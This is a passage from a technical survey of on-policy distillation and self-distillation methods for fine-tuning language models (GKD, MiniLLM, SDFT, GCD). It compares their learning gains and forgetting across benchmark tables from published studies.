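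One remedy is to renew the samples. Chen and colleagues' Iterative-SFT did this once per epoch and caused little or no forgetting. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies the idea to a model that learns one task after another. The latest version of the model answers a few prompts from earlier tasks, and the answers that pass a task-reward filter are added to the training data as ordinary SFT examples. Replaying low-scoring answers did worse than replaying the original demonstrations. The paper concludes that the method works because the replayed answers match the model's own distribution, but the low-scoring answers also came from the model, so the filter must matter too. The filter needs a reward for each earlier task, so a developer who has only demonstrations can't use the method.

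## On-policy distillation from a separate teacher

Rewritten answers match the model only at the start of training. On-policy distillation avoids this problem by having the student write new text throughout training, while a second model, the teacher, scores every token. The developer no longer needs a reward but does need a teacher that is good at the task.

### From DAgger to language models

The idea comes from DAgger, in which a learner acts and an expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reaches. Ross and colleagues also let the expert act some of the time in early rounds, because a poor learner reaches many situations that a better one never would.

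Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, replaced the expert with a larger language model. Instead of one correct action, it supplies a probability for every possible next token. Their method, Generalized Knowledge Distillation (GKD), minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GKD}} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{dataset}}\left[D(y)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{student}}\left[D(y)\right],$$

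where $D(y)$ is the divergence between the teacher's and the student's next-token probabilities, averaged over the positions in answer $y$. The developer chooses the divergence and also $\lambda$, the share of the training text that the student writes. At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary distillation on fixed text, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is fully on-policy. The gradient ignores the effect of the weights on which texts the student samples. This keeps training stable and close to supervised learning.

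The experiments used T5 models, with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 to 800 million. On summarisation, translation and arithmetic, on-policy GKD improved the students about twice as much as the usual distillation methods did. In summarisation, it did better with 5 per cent of the articles and no reference summaries than ordinary distillation did with the whole dataset. The best divergence depended on the task. Reverse KL did much better than forward KL when the training data were general instructions, but forward KL did well on arithmetic.

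In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) worked on the same problem at the same time. They minimised the reverse KL between the student's and teacher's distributions over whole answers, and showed that its gradient is a policy gradient. The reward for each token is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, and each token also gets credit for the rewards of all the tokens after it. Developers can therefore run distillation with reinforcement learning software.

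The approach also brought some of the problems of reinforcement learning. The updates were noisy, small students discovered that the teacher gave high scores to repeated phrases, and the summed reward favoured short or even empty answers. Gu and colleagues made three corrections:

- They computed the reward for the immediate token exactly, by summing over the vocabulary.
- They sampled each token from a blend of 20 per cent teacher and 80 per cent student, much as DAgger's expert sometimes takes the controls.
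- They divided the later rewards by the number of remaining tokens.

They also kept training the student on ordinary pretraining text to preserve its scores on standard benchmarks, so they didn't rely on its own samples alone to prevent forgetting.

### The algorithm

Thinking Machines Lab uses a simpler version with four steps:

1. The student samples an answer, and the program records the log-probability of each token.
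2. The teacher reads the answer in a single pass and returns its own log-probability for each of those tokens.
3. The program subtracts the student's log-probability from the teacher's:

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

4. A policy gradient update uses $A_t$ as the advantage of token $t$.

The average of $A_t$ over the student's samples is minus the reverse KL at that position. Unlike MiniLLM, this method credits each token only for itself. The researchers tried including later tokens and found no improvement. The teacher can score an answer before the student finishes it, so training can use short or partial answers.

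Take the model that answered "21" to an arithmetic problem. Suppose the question was 5 + 2 × 3, and the student wrote "5 + 2 = 7, so 7 × 3 = 21". With invented probabilities, the rewards might be:

| Text | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 2 | 0.70 | 0.75 | +0.07 |
| = | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| 7 | 0.98 | 0.99 | +0.01 |
| , so 7 × 3 = | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.29 |
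| 21 | 0.97 | 0.98 | +0.01 |

The teacher predicts "×" after "5 + 2", so nearly all the penalty falls on the equals sign. The final "21" gets no penalty because 7 × 3 is 21. GRPO would treat every token in this answer alike.

Thinking Machines Lab found the same pattern in a real answer to a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated the question as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher penalized the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning, not the wrong final answer.

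Scoring only the sampled token adds noise. Suppose that after "5 + 2" the student gives "=" a probability of 0.60, "×" 0.35 and one other token 0.05, while the teacher gives them 0.03, 0.95 and 0.02. If the student samples "=", the update raises the logit of "×" by 1.05. If it samples "×", the increase is only 0.65. The average over all samples is 0.87, and a program with the teacher's full distribution can apply exactly that increase every time. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, reports that this noise often makes training unstable, and uses the full vocabulary instead.

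Thinking Machines Lab calls the reverse KL reward "unhackable", because a low KL always means the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behaviour. The repeated phrases in MiniLLM are a reason to be cautious about this claim. A teacher whose context contains the same phrase five times in a row will probably predict a sixth, so it may give bad text a high score. When tokens get credit for later rewards, training can reinforce tokens that lead to such text. The simpler version, which credits each token only with its own reward, avoids this, but it probably does little to correct a student that is already repeating itself.

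### Cost

The figures that drew most attention to the method come from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The Qwen team took an 8-billion-parameter model that had already trained on a teacher's answers, then continued with either reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation, using only mathematics and code problems:

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
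| Starting model | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the compute. That figure excludes the long training of the teacher, a larger Qwen3 model. The method therefore saves compute for someone who already has a good teacher, but it doesn't make reinforcement learning unnecessary.

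The report also suggests that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve. The share of AIME 2024 problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0 to 93.3 per cent, while reinforcement learning left it at 90.0. But AIME has 30 problems a year, so the gain is one problem. AIME 2025 showed the same pattern, also with a gain of one problem.

Thinking Machines Lab tried to replicate the saving. It first ran SFT on Qwen3-8B-Base with 400,000 prompts and answers from a reasoning model, which brought the model to 60 per cent on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70 per cent in about 150 steps. The lab extrapolated the SFT trend and estimated that SFT alone would need about 2 million prompts to match that. On that estimate, distillation used a ninth of the compute if the SFT answers already existed and about a thirtieth if a teacher had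 to write them.

Those ratios cover only the improvement from 60 to 70 per cent. The first round of SFT used more compute than the distillation, and including it in both totals reduces the ratios to between three and five, by the lab's estimates of computing operations. The ratios also depend on the SFT trend continuing to 2 million prompts, which nobody tested.

Another experiment helps explain why distillation is so fast. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than ten steps. They suggest that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy, and that a student can learn the strategy quickly once a teacher has it. In a separate run, the student trained on a single mathematics problem, sampling 5,120 answers to it, and still came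 close to its teacher's AIME score.

### Facts from SFT, behaviour from distillation

Unlike the previous results, the company-assistant experiment measures forgetting, because it starts with a model that already has abilities it could lose. Thinking Machines Lab wanted Qwen3-8B to learn the contents of internal company documents and still work as a chat assistant. The researchers tested its knowledge with questions about the documents and its behaviour with IFEval.

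First, they fine-tuned the model on the documents. This taught it many of the facts but nearly halved its IFEval score. They then mixed in chat data, which consisted of the original Qwen3-8B's answers to general prompts from the Tulu 3 collection. A mix of 70 per cent documents and 30 per cent chat prevented most of the forgetting, but no mix prevented all of it. With LoRA, the model learned less and still forgot.

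In the last stage, the fine-tuned model became the student and the original Qwen3-8B the teacher. The student answered the Tulu 3 prompts, and the teacher scored its tokens. The documents played no part in this stage. The scores, in per cent, were:

| Model | Document questions | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18 | 85 |
| Fine-tuned on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| Fine-tuned on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
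| The same, then distilled from the original | 41 | 83 |

The final model gained 23 points on the new task and lost 2 on IFEval, compared with a gain of 25 and a loss of 40 from fine-tuning on documents alone.

Fine-tuning taught the student the facts, and distillation then restored its behaviour. The teacher couldn't have supplied the facts, since it answered only 18 per cent of the document questions correctly. The student's rise from 36 to 41 per cent during distillation therefore probably came from getting better at using the facts it had already learned.

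The choice of prompts must have mattered too. The student rarely needed to mention the company on general chat prompts, so distillation had little chance to remove the new facts. If the prompts had been questions about the documents, a teacher without those facts would have pushed the student back towards its old guesses.

This is encouraging evidence that a developer can let SFT do some damage and repair it afterwards. But it comes from one model and one old ability, and the repair used prompts of the same general kind as the test. Abilities that the Tulu 3 prompts don't exercise may not have recovered. The developer also needs to know which behaviours to restore, whereas reinforcement learning reportedly preserves old abilities without anyone having to list them.

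### Students that outperform a damaged teacher

In the assistant experiment, the teacher was better than the student at the target behaviour. Two small studies tested what happens when SFT has damaged the teacher. Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, defines a state as the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and argues that forgetting depends on whose states a method trains on. SFT uses states from the dataset, while on-policy distillation uses the student's own. A damaged teacher may write poor answers because an early mistake leads it into bad states, yet still predict the next step well in an answer the student has begun.

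Nie trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base on GSM8K and measured forgetting on TruthfulQA and part of MMLU. One teacher came from a mild SFT run. Another came from a deliberately harsh one, with five epochs at a high learning rate. The scores, in per cent, were:

| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.8 | 30.0 | 43.6 |
| Mild SFT | 51.2 | 29.5 | 44.4 |
| Harsh SFT | 42.0 | 24.5 | 36.4 |
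| Distilled from the mild SFT model | 51.2 | 29.0 | 43.4 |
| Distilled from the harsh SFT model | 46.6 | 27.5 | 43.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 47.2 | 29.0 | 44.2 |

The student of the harsh SFT model outperformed its teacher on all three tests. It also forgot much less, even though both models ended up about equally far from the initial model by a measure based on the words in their answers. Nie takes this as evidence that the amount of drift doesn't determine forgetting, but a measure of word use may miss much of the drift.

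In this study, the teacher continued the student's partial answers, and the student then trained on those continuations with the SFT loss. This is closer to DAgger than to the per-token distillation algorithm. When Nie compared next-token probabilities instead, the student's GSM8K score fell to 4.0 per cent.

In the same table, mild SFT gained more on GSM8K than reinforcement learning did and forgot no more. Training on dataset states therefore did no harm at gentle settings, which fits poorly with the thesis. The scores are consistent with tests of only 200 to 500 questions. Of the student's three leads over its damaged teacher, only the one on MMLU is large enough to be unlikely by chance with so few questions.

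A similar result appears in a blog post by nrehiew, *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens*. The task was to fix a bug in a program without changing anything else, and LiveCodeBench measured forgetting of general coding skill. One teacher learned the task through SFT and another through reinforcement learning. A student of each then learned by on-policy distillation:

| | Unnecessary changes (lower is better) | LiveCodeBench |
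|---|---|---|
| SFT teacher | 0.450 | 28.6 |
| Its student | 0.059 | 29.7 |
| Reinforcement learning teacher | 0.063 | 32.0 |
| Its student | 0.055 | 31.4 |

The SFT teacher's student learned to make far smaller edits than its teacher. nrehiew concludes that the source of the training text matters a lot and the teacher perhaps less than expected. That seems right for the new task, but for forgetting the teacher seems to matter more than the source of the text, because the SFT teacher's student scored only 1.1 points above its teacher and 1.7 points below the other student.

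These results suggest that developers who have only demonstrations could train a specialist with SFT, accept the forgetting this causes, and distil the new skill from the specialist into the original model. *OPDArena* tested a similar approach in mathematics. The student forgot less than its SFT-trained teacher but also learned far less.

### What the method requires of student and teacher

A student can learn only from tokens it samples. Suppose the teacher gives the correct name a probability of 0.9 and a wrong name 0.1, while the student gives them 0.001 and 0.999. The correct name would earn a large reward of 6.8, but the student samples it only once in a thousand attempts.

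Using the full vocabulary doesn't remove this limit. The exact reverse KL update raises the correct name's logit by about 0.009, compared with 0.999 under SFT. Forward KL would raise it by 0.899, even on text the student wrote. The obstacle in this example is reverse KL, which weights each token by the student's own probability, much as DFT does. On-policy sampling adds a separate obstacle, because the student must first generate a context where the fact belongs.

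For this reason, Thinking Machines Lab describes SFT as making new tokens possible and reverse KL as choosing among tokens that are already possible. Agarwal and colleagues likewise assume the student can already write adequate answers, and they started from models that had undergone SFT.

Skipping that stage can greatly reduce the student's accuracy. *P$^2$-MOPD* (2026) distilled several specialist teachers into one student. For one of the two students tested, accuracy on the medical test MedQA fell from 44.1 to 5.2 per cent. With an SFT warm-up it fell only to 38.3, and other variants of the method raised it to between 48.9 and 55.2.

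A stronger teacher can produce worse results if it is less similar to the student. *MOPD* (2026) compared two mathematics teachers for the student Qwen3-30B-A3B, a closely related model trained with reinforcement learning and the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B. With the related teacher, the student scored 51.5 per cent on AIME 2025 when the loss used only sampled tokens, and 51.8 per cent when it gave more detailed feedback by comparing the most probable tokens at each position. With the larger teacher, the student scored 45.6 per cent with sampled tokens and 0.9 per cent with the more detailed feedback.

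Standard on-policy distillation also substantially lowered a Gemma model's scores in mathematics, code and science in *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026), which concludes that the method can be unstable when the student is already strong. In *OPDArena*, too, a student learning from Qwen3-8B lost accuracy both in mathematics and elsewhere. These results show that sampling from the student doesn't protect it from an unsuitable teacher.

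The developer also needs the teacher's probabilities for text the student has written. Anyone can compute these with an open-weight model, but companies that sell access to closed models generally don't provide them. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert writes that developers of open models use closed ones mainly as a source of SFT data, not as teachers during reinforcement learning. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best source even for SFT.

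### Use in 2026 models

Several laboratories that publish their training recipes now use on-policy distillation, most of them to combine skills. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains that when a model learns mathematics, code and tool use one after another through reinforcement learning, it tends to lose some of each skill while learning the next. Laboratories therefore train a separate specialist for each skill and distil them all into one student. The specialists are usually the same size as the student and come from the same base model, which avoids the kind of mismatch that caused trouble with the larger mathematics teacher.

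The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) introduced this method as multi-teacher on-policy distillation. *DeepSeek-V4* replaces the previous model's mixed reinforcement learning stage with distillation from more than ten teachers, each trained with SFT and then GRPO. Storing a teacher's probabilities for more than 100,000 possible tokens at every position would take too much memory, so the training program saves the teacher's last hidden state and recomputes the probabilities as needed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller version with two teachers, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. The task type determines which teacher scores an answer.

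Distillation doesn't always come last. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) places it between SFT and reinforcement learning.

Some laboratories use on-policy distillation to counter forgetting. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that a series of reinforcement learning stages with different goals caused the model to gradually lose earlier skills. The developers added a final stage in which the models saved at the end of earlier stages served as teachers, each on prompts from its own training. This is the assistant experiment on a larger scale, except that reinforcement learning caused some of the forgetting. The lost skills suggest that the low forgetting seen in single-task experiments may not hold over a long sequence of tasks.

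A separate teacher can also keep the student from drifting in the first place. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA used a frozen copy of the student from before distillation as the teacher on 5 per cent of the prompts. At first the two models agree, so the reward on these prompts is zero. As the student changes, the reward pulls it back towards the copy, like the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. In a second stage, NVIDIA replaced the reasoning and agentic teachers with a frozen copy of the student from the end of the first stage, to preserve those skills. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) reports that MiMo-V2.5 also includes a frozen copy of the student among its teachers.

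Adoption on this scale shows that the method is practical, but it is weak evidence that on-policy sampling is what preserves old skills, since these recipes also rely on closely matched teachers and carefully chosen prompts. The preservation is also incomplete. The MiMo-V2-Flash report compares the final model with the best teacher in each area, and in some areas that teacher was an earlier version of the student. By nrehiew's reading, the final model fell short of its teacher only in such areas and on BrowseComp, a test of web research. Where the teacher was an earlier version of the student, a shortfall means that the student had forgotten something.

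## The model as its own teacher

A developer who has only demonstrations may not have a good teacher for on-policy distillation. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld and colleagues use the student as its own teacher. A language model that can't solve a problem unaided can often solve it with a worked answer in its prompt. Their method, Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), therefore uses the model with the demonstration in its prompt as the teacher and the same model without it as the student. Yang and colleagues' rewriting method relies on the same ability, but its model writes the answers once, before training, while the student in SDFT writes new answers at every step.

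### One training step

For each question, SDFT does the following:

1. The student sees only the question and writes an answer.
2. The teacher sees the question, the demonstration and the instruction "Now answer with a response of your own, including the thinking process". It doesn't write anything. The program places the student's answer after this prompt and records the teacher's probability for every possible token at each position.
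3. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights $\phi$ move slightly towards the student's weights $\theta$:

$$\phi \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\phi + \alpha\,\theta$$

Here $\alpha$ is between 0.01 and 0.05. The result is an EMA teacher, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the student's.

In the example of the £40 coat with a 15 per cent discount, the demonstration was "40 × 0.15 = 6; 40 − 6 = 34". Suppose the student writes "To find the new price, we first work out the discount. 15% of £40 is £5". Because the teacher is instructed to respond in its own words, its predictions for the opening sentence are much like the student's, so training hardly changes the student's predictions there. Their predictions differ at the amount of the discount. In invented figures, the student might give "6" a probability of 0.6 and "5" a probability of 0.3,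 while the teacher might give them 0.97 and 0.01. The update therefore corrects the arithmetic with little effect on the style.

### The implicit reward

SDFT can also be read as reinforcement learning. Suppose that at step $k$ the aim is to maximise a reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the current policy $\pi_k$. As in Wang, Cheng and colleagues' derivation for SFT, solving the formula for the best policy $\pi^*$ gives the reward

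$$r(y,x) = \beta\left[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_k(y \mid x)\right] + C,$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on the answer. Nobody knows $\pi^*$, so Shenfeld and colleagues assume that the model with a demonstration $c$ in view is close to it, that is, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \approx \pi(y \mid x, c)$. Substituting this and dropping the constants leaves

$$r(y,x,c) = \log \pi(y \mid x, c) - \log \pi_k(y \mid x).$$

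An answer gets a positive reward if seeing the demonstration makes it more likely. The reward is a sum over tokens. In the coat example, "6" gets $\ln(0.97/0.6) = 0.48$ and "5" gets $\ln(0.01/0.3) = -3.40$. As with a separate teacher, the average reward over the student's own answers is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, so a policy gradient step on this reward also reduces the divergence.

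The same formula would produce a reward from any text in the prompt, including a wrong demonstration, so whether the reward is useful depends on the assumption. The teacher must be nearly as accurate as the best policy, and about as close to the current model as an equally accurate policy can be.

The researchers tested both conditions on tool use. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42 per cent of the examples unaided and 100 per cent when shown the demonstration. The researchers read 50 of the teacher's answers and found the reasoning valid in all of them. The teacher was 0.68 nats from the initial model, compared with 1.26 for a model trained with SFT.

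This is reasonable evidence that the teacher is useful, but not that it is close to optimal. The teacher's prompt contained the correct call, so perfect accuracy is unsurprising. The divergence shows only that the teacher is closer to the base model than one SFT model is, and another accurate policy could be closer still. The accuracy and divergence figures are also not quite consistent. The formula for the nearest correct distribution implies that a policy that is always right must be at least $-\ln 0.42 = 0.87$ nats from one that is right 42 per cent of the time. The paper measured accuracy by taking the most likely token at each step, so the success rates for sampled answers may have been different.

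The distance also depends on what the teacher sees. In *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Davion and Rui (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a frozen self-teacher on logic puzzles, multi-step factual questions and mathematics. The teacher saw a demonstration, feedback on an earlier attempt or a rephrased question. The type of context that caused the most drift per token typically caused about seven times as much as the type that caused the least. Changing which model wrote the extra text typically changed drift by a factor of only 1.4. Yet average accuracy on old tasks never changed by more than 3.0 points, and its correlation with drift per token was weak (−0.19).

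The largest drift, 4.10 nats per token, came from demonstrations on the logic puzzles, in a model whose answers averaged only five tokens. A teacher that has already seen the answer has little need to reason towards it, and the student may have learned to reason less too.

### Forward or reverse KL

The derivation leads to reverse KL, but Shenfeld and colleagues report that forward KL worked best in practice. With forward KL, the update is no longer a policy gradient for the implicit reward. The change probably matters most for teaching new material, because when the student assigns a token low probability, forward KL raises that probability much faster than reverse KL does.

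It is unclear which KL direction produced each published result. The paper's pseudocode uses the reverse KL gradient, and Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, had to change the released code to use forward KL.

### Three skills

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning. They compared SDFT with SFT, DFT and SFT followed by distillation from the original model on general prompts, the repair that Thinking Machines Lab had used for its company assistant. Each cell gives accuracy on the new task, followed by the average on six old tasks:

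| | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| SFT, then distillation | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| DFT | 54.8 / 60.2 | 64.2 / 60.8 | 36.2 / 64.0 |
| SDFT | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

SDFT produced the largest gains on every task, with at most one point of forgetting. After training on chemistry, the IFEval score fell from 74.3 to 35.3 with SFT, but only to 66.8 with SDFT. The later distillation recovered roughly half to four-fifths of what SFT had lost.

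DFT did better here than in Diao and colleagues' experiments, where it forgot more than SFT on two of three models. Here it forgot less than half as much as SFT when trained on chemistry or medicine, and about half as much when trained on tool use. But it also learned 11.4 points less than SFT on chemistry, and its score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, fell by 7.7 to 9.1 points after training on each of the three tasks. How much forgetting DFT prevents seems to depend heavily on the task and the demonstrations.

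The comparison probably exaggerates SFT's forgetting, because the researchers chose every method's settings by accuracy on the new task alone. Joshi and colleagues later found that SFT could compete with SDFT when both were also tuned for retention. Less random sampling alone doesn't seem to explain SDFT's gains on the new tasks, though it might explain DFT's. SDFT kept its lead over SFT and the initial model even when a problem counted as solved if any of up to 128 attempts succeeded.

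They then trained one model on the three skills in sequence. With SDFT, the model learned each skill and kept the earlier ones. With SFT, performance on a skill dropped soon after training moved to the next.

A rerun by another group was less clear-cut. Thinking Machines' *Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT)*, a guide to running the method on the company's training service, reports a sequence of two tasks with the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. This version keeps the teacher frozen and compares only its 20 most probable tokens. Each cell gives accuracy on tool use, followed by chemistry:

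| Method | Learning rate | After tool-use training | After chemistry training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.9 / 46.4 | – |
| SFT | 0.0005 | 67.0 / 29.2 | 68.0 / 63.7 |
| SFT | 0.001 | 69.1 / 37.1 | 8.2 / 64.7 |
| SDFT | 0.0005 | 66.0 / 46.6 | 61.9 / 63.5 |
| SDFT | 0.001 | 67.0 / 53.6 | 35.1 / 60.8 |

SDFT protected the model's existing chemistry ability during tool-use training, while SFT did not. In the second stage, at the lower learning rate, the model trained with SDFT lost everything it had gained on tool use, while the one trained with SFT lost nothing. Thinking Machines counts the SDFT result as 94 per cent retention, but its score of 61.9 is the same as the model's score before any training. At the higher learning rate both methods did badly, and SFT did worse.

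Some of these collapses may not mean that the model lost the skill. In a further SFT run, at a learning rate of 0.0001, tool-use accuracy was 8.2 per cent after training on tool use and 65.0 per cent after training on chemistry. The model must have kept the ability in some form, since chemistry questions couldn't have taught it. The test has only 97 questions, so SDFT's gain of 4.1 points in the first stage amounts to four questions.

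### New facts

Although the student won't write a fact it has never seen, the self-teacher has the fact in its prompt, so it can give the correct token a high probability wherever the student's answer calls for it. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after the model's training data ended. GPT-5 wrote questions and answers about the articles. Some of the test questions were indirect, such as which countries needed international aid that year.

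| | All details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 |
| Further pretraining on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| SDFT | 89 | 98 |
| No training, with the right article in the prompt | 91 | 100 |

The advantage on indirect questions suggests that SDFT made the facts more usable, not just easier to repeat. The teacher saw both the article and the answer. When it saw only the article, strict accuracy fell to 75 per cent, and when it saw only the answer, accuracy was lower still. The paper's measurements of forgetting cover the three skills but not these facts.

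*MIXSD* reports that measurement for a similar method. Its experiments on invented facts included on-policy self-distillation with eight student answers per question. All three Qwen3 models learned 99 or 100 per cent of the facts. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters then averaged 60.6 and 61.8 on old tasks, well above their averages after SFT. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's average fell to 5.1, even lower than after SFT. A self-teacher can therefore teach new facts, but training on the student's own answers doesn't reliably limit the damage to old tasks.

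### Reasoning models, size and cost

Demonstrations often give only a final answer, and SFT on short answers can teach a reasoning model to stop reasoning. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical answers without any reasoning. SFT lowered its accuracy from 31.2 to 23.5 per cent and its average response length from 4,612 to 3,273 tokens. SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7 per cent, with an average length of 4,180 tokens. The teacher saw the short answer but still reasoned in its usual style, so training did not push the student toward short responses. Thinking Machines warns that SDFT will probably work poorly with Qwen3.5 and 3.6 models that produce long reasoning, unless developers regenerate the demonstrations.

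The method also needs a model that can use a demonstration well. On chemistry, SDFT scored below SFT with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but four points above it with the 7-billion model and seven points above it with the 14-billion model.

SDFT takes about 2.5 times the compute and four times the wall-clock time of SFT because the model generates answers during training. But it needs only one answer per question, while GRPO needs a group of them. Sampling more answers with SDFT brought little improvement.

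Students sometimes copied phrases that make sense only for the teacher, such as "Based on the text", although they had been given no text. Leaving the first few tokens of each answer out of the loss mostly prevented this, though the authors call it a heuristic fix. They also found it difficult to turn a model that doesn't reason at length into one that does, presumably because the teacher shares the habits of the model it comes from.

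### Gold-Conditioned Distillation

Zhu and colleagues keep the self-teacher but drop the student's answers. They argue that on unfamiliar material these answers are often wrong, and that a teacher's predictions partway through a wrong answer may be a poor guide. Their method, Gold-Conditioned Distillation (GCD), compares teacher and student along the demonstration $y^*$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GCD}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\Big(\mathrm{sg}\big[\pi_\phi(\cdot \mid x, y^*, y^*_{<t})\big]\,\Big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y^*_{<t})\Big)$$

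The teacher's prompt contains the full answer and asks the model to repeat it. In practice, the teacher still leaves some probability on other tokens. If it were always certain of the next token, this would be ordinary SFT. Suppose the demonstration contains "mass", but the student gives "mass" a probability of 0.1 and "weight" 0.7. SFT pushes the logit of "mass" up by 0.9 and that of "weight" down by 0.7. If the teacher gives the two words 0.55 and 0.35, GCD pushes "mass" up by 0.45 and "weight" down by 0.35, and the push disappears once the student matches the teacher. GCD needs no sampling during training.

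The researchers trained four models with SFT, SDFT and GCD, using the same learning rate for all three methods on each model. Each cell gives accuracy on tool use, followed by the average on five old tasks:

| | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Base | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.0 / 64.4 | 36.1 / 62.0 | 52.6 / 66.0 | 55.7 / 63.6 |
| SFT | 60.8 / 59.7 | 62.9 / 57.0 | 66.0 / 64.0 | 62.9 / 60.8 |
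| SDFT | 55.7 / 61.7 | 60.8 / 60.4 | 35.1 / 66.0 | 63.9 / 59.1 |
| GCD | 66.3 / 59.7 | 71.1 / 57.7 | 67.0 / 64.8 | 65.0 / 61.2 |

SDFT retained the most on three of the four models but learned less than GCD on all of them. On Llama, SDFT reduced tool-use accuracy from 52.57 to 35.05 per cent, and five random seeds gave nearly the same result. The old-task average didn't change, so the model hadn't become worse in general. The paper doesn't explain the drop. SDFT's settings might be the cause, because the researchers varied its learning rate only on the recent-news task.

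Tool use was GCD's best case, but GCD's average accuracy across tool use and three sets of science questions was only 0.6 to 1.8 points above SFT's.

The recent-news task tests facts again. Its 400 training questions concern events after the models' training data ended. The researchers trained on paraphrased questions and answers and tested on the original wording, so memorising the text wasn't enough:

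| | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Base | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.5 / 64.4 | 1.0 / 62.0 | 0.3 / 66.0 |
| SFT | 36.8 / 57.4 | 35.5 / 54.7 | 48.3 / 60.5 |
| SDFT | 10.3 / 59.7 | 7.8 / 57.6 | 5.8 / 65.1 |
| GCD | 38.0 / 57.9 | 38.8 / 54.4 | 45.8 / 61.9 |

SDFT barely learned the facts at any learning rate tested. It still lost more than four points on old tasks with each Qwen model, so learning less didn't prevent forgetting. GCD learned and forgot about as much as SFT, with most of the forgetting on TruthfulQA.

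These results differ from those on natural disasters, where SDFT had an easier task. There, the teacher was given a whole article as well as the answer. In the news test it was given only a short answer, the weakest of the three kinds of context in Shenfeld and colleagues' own comparison. The news runs were also short, at about 50 updates (four passes through 400 examples in batches of 32). That was enough for SFT and GCD, but perhaps not for a student that must first generate something close to the right answer. SDFT can teach facts, but it seems to need richer material and more training than SFT does.

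### Soft targets or own samples

SDFT differs from SFT in two ways, either of which could explain its results. It trains on the student's own answers, and it uses soft targets, meaning probabilities for many tokens instead of one correct token.

Shenfeld and colleagues argue for training the student on its own samples. On tool use, they compared SDFT with two methods that use answers the teacher had written in advance: SFT on those answers, and training the student to match the teacher's probabilities on them. Both did better than SFT trained on the original demonstrations, but neither matched SDFT. This suggests that sampling from the student helps it learn the new task. They don't report forgetting for this comparison.

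Comparing GCD with SFT isolates the effect of soft targets, since both train on the same text. On tool use, GCD improved learning by 1.0 to 8.2 points over SFT and retention by 0.0 to 0.8 points. On recent news, the difference in retention ranged from −0.3 to +1.4 points. Soft targets therefore improved learning but did little to reduce forgetting.

The benefit depends on which alternative tokens the teacher gives probability to. Zhu and colleagues looked at positions where the teacher's prediction of the demonstrated token was uncertain. The initial model gave that token an average probability of 0.10, the teacher 0.55, the SFT model 0.94 and the GCD model 0.86. Many of the teacher's alternatives were also likely under the initial model, and they changed with the context. Label smoothing, which spreads a little probability evenly over the vocabulary, improved accuracy over SFT by at most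 about three points and sometimes reduced it. A KL penalty towards the initial model didn't improve learning of the news.

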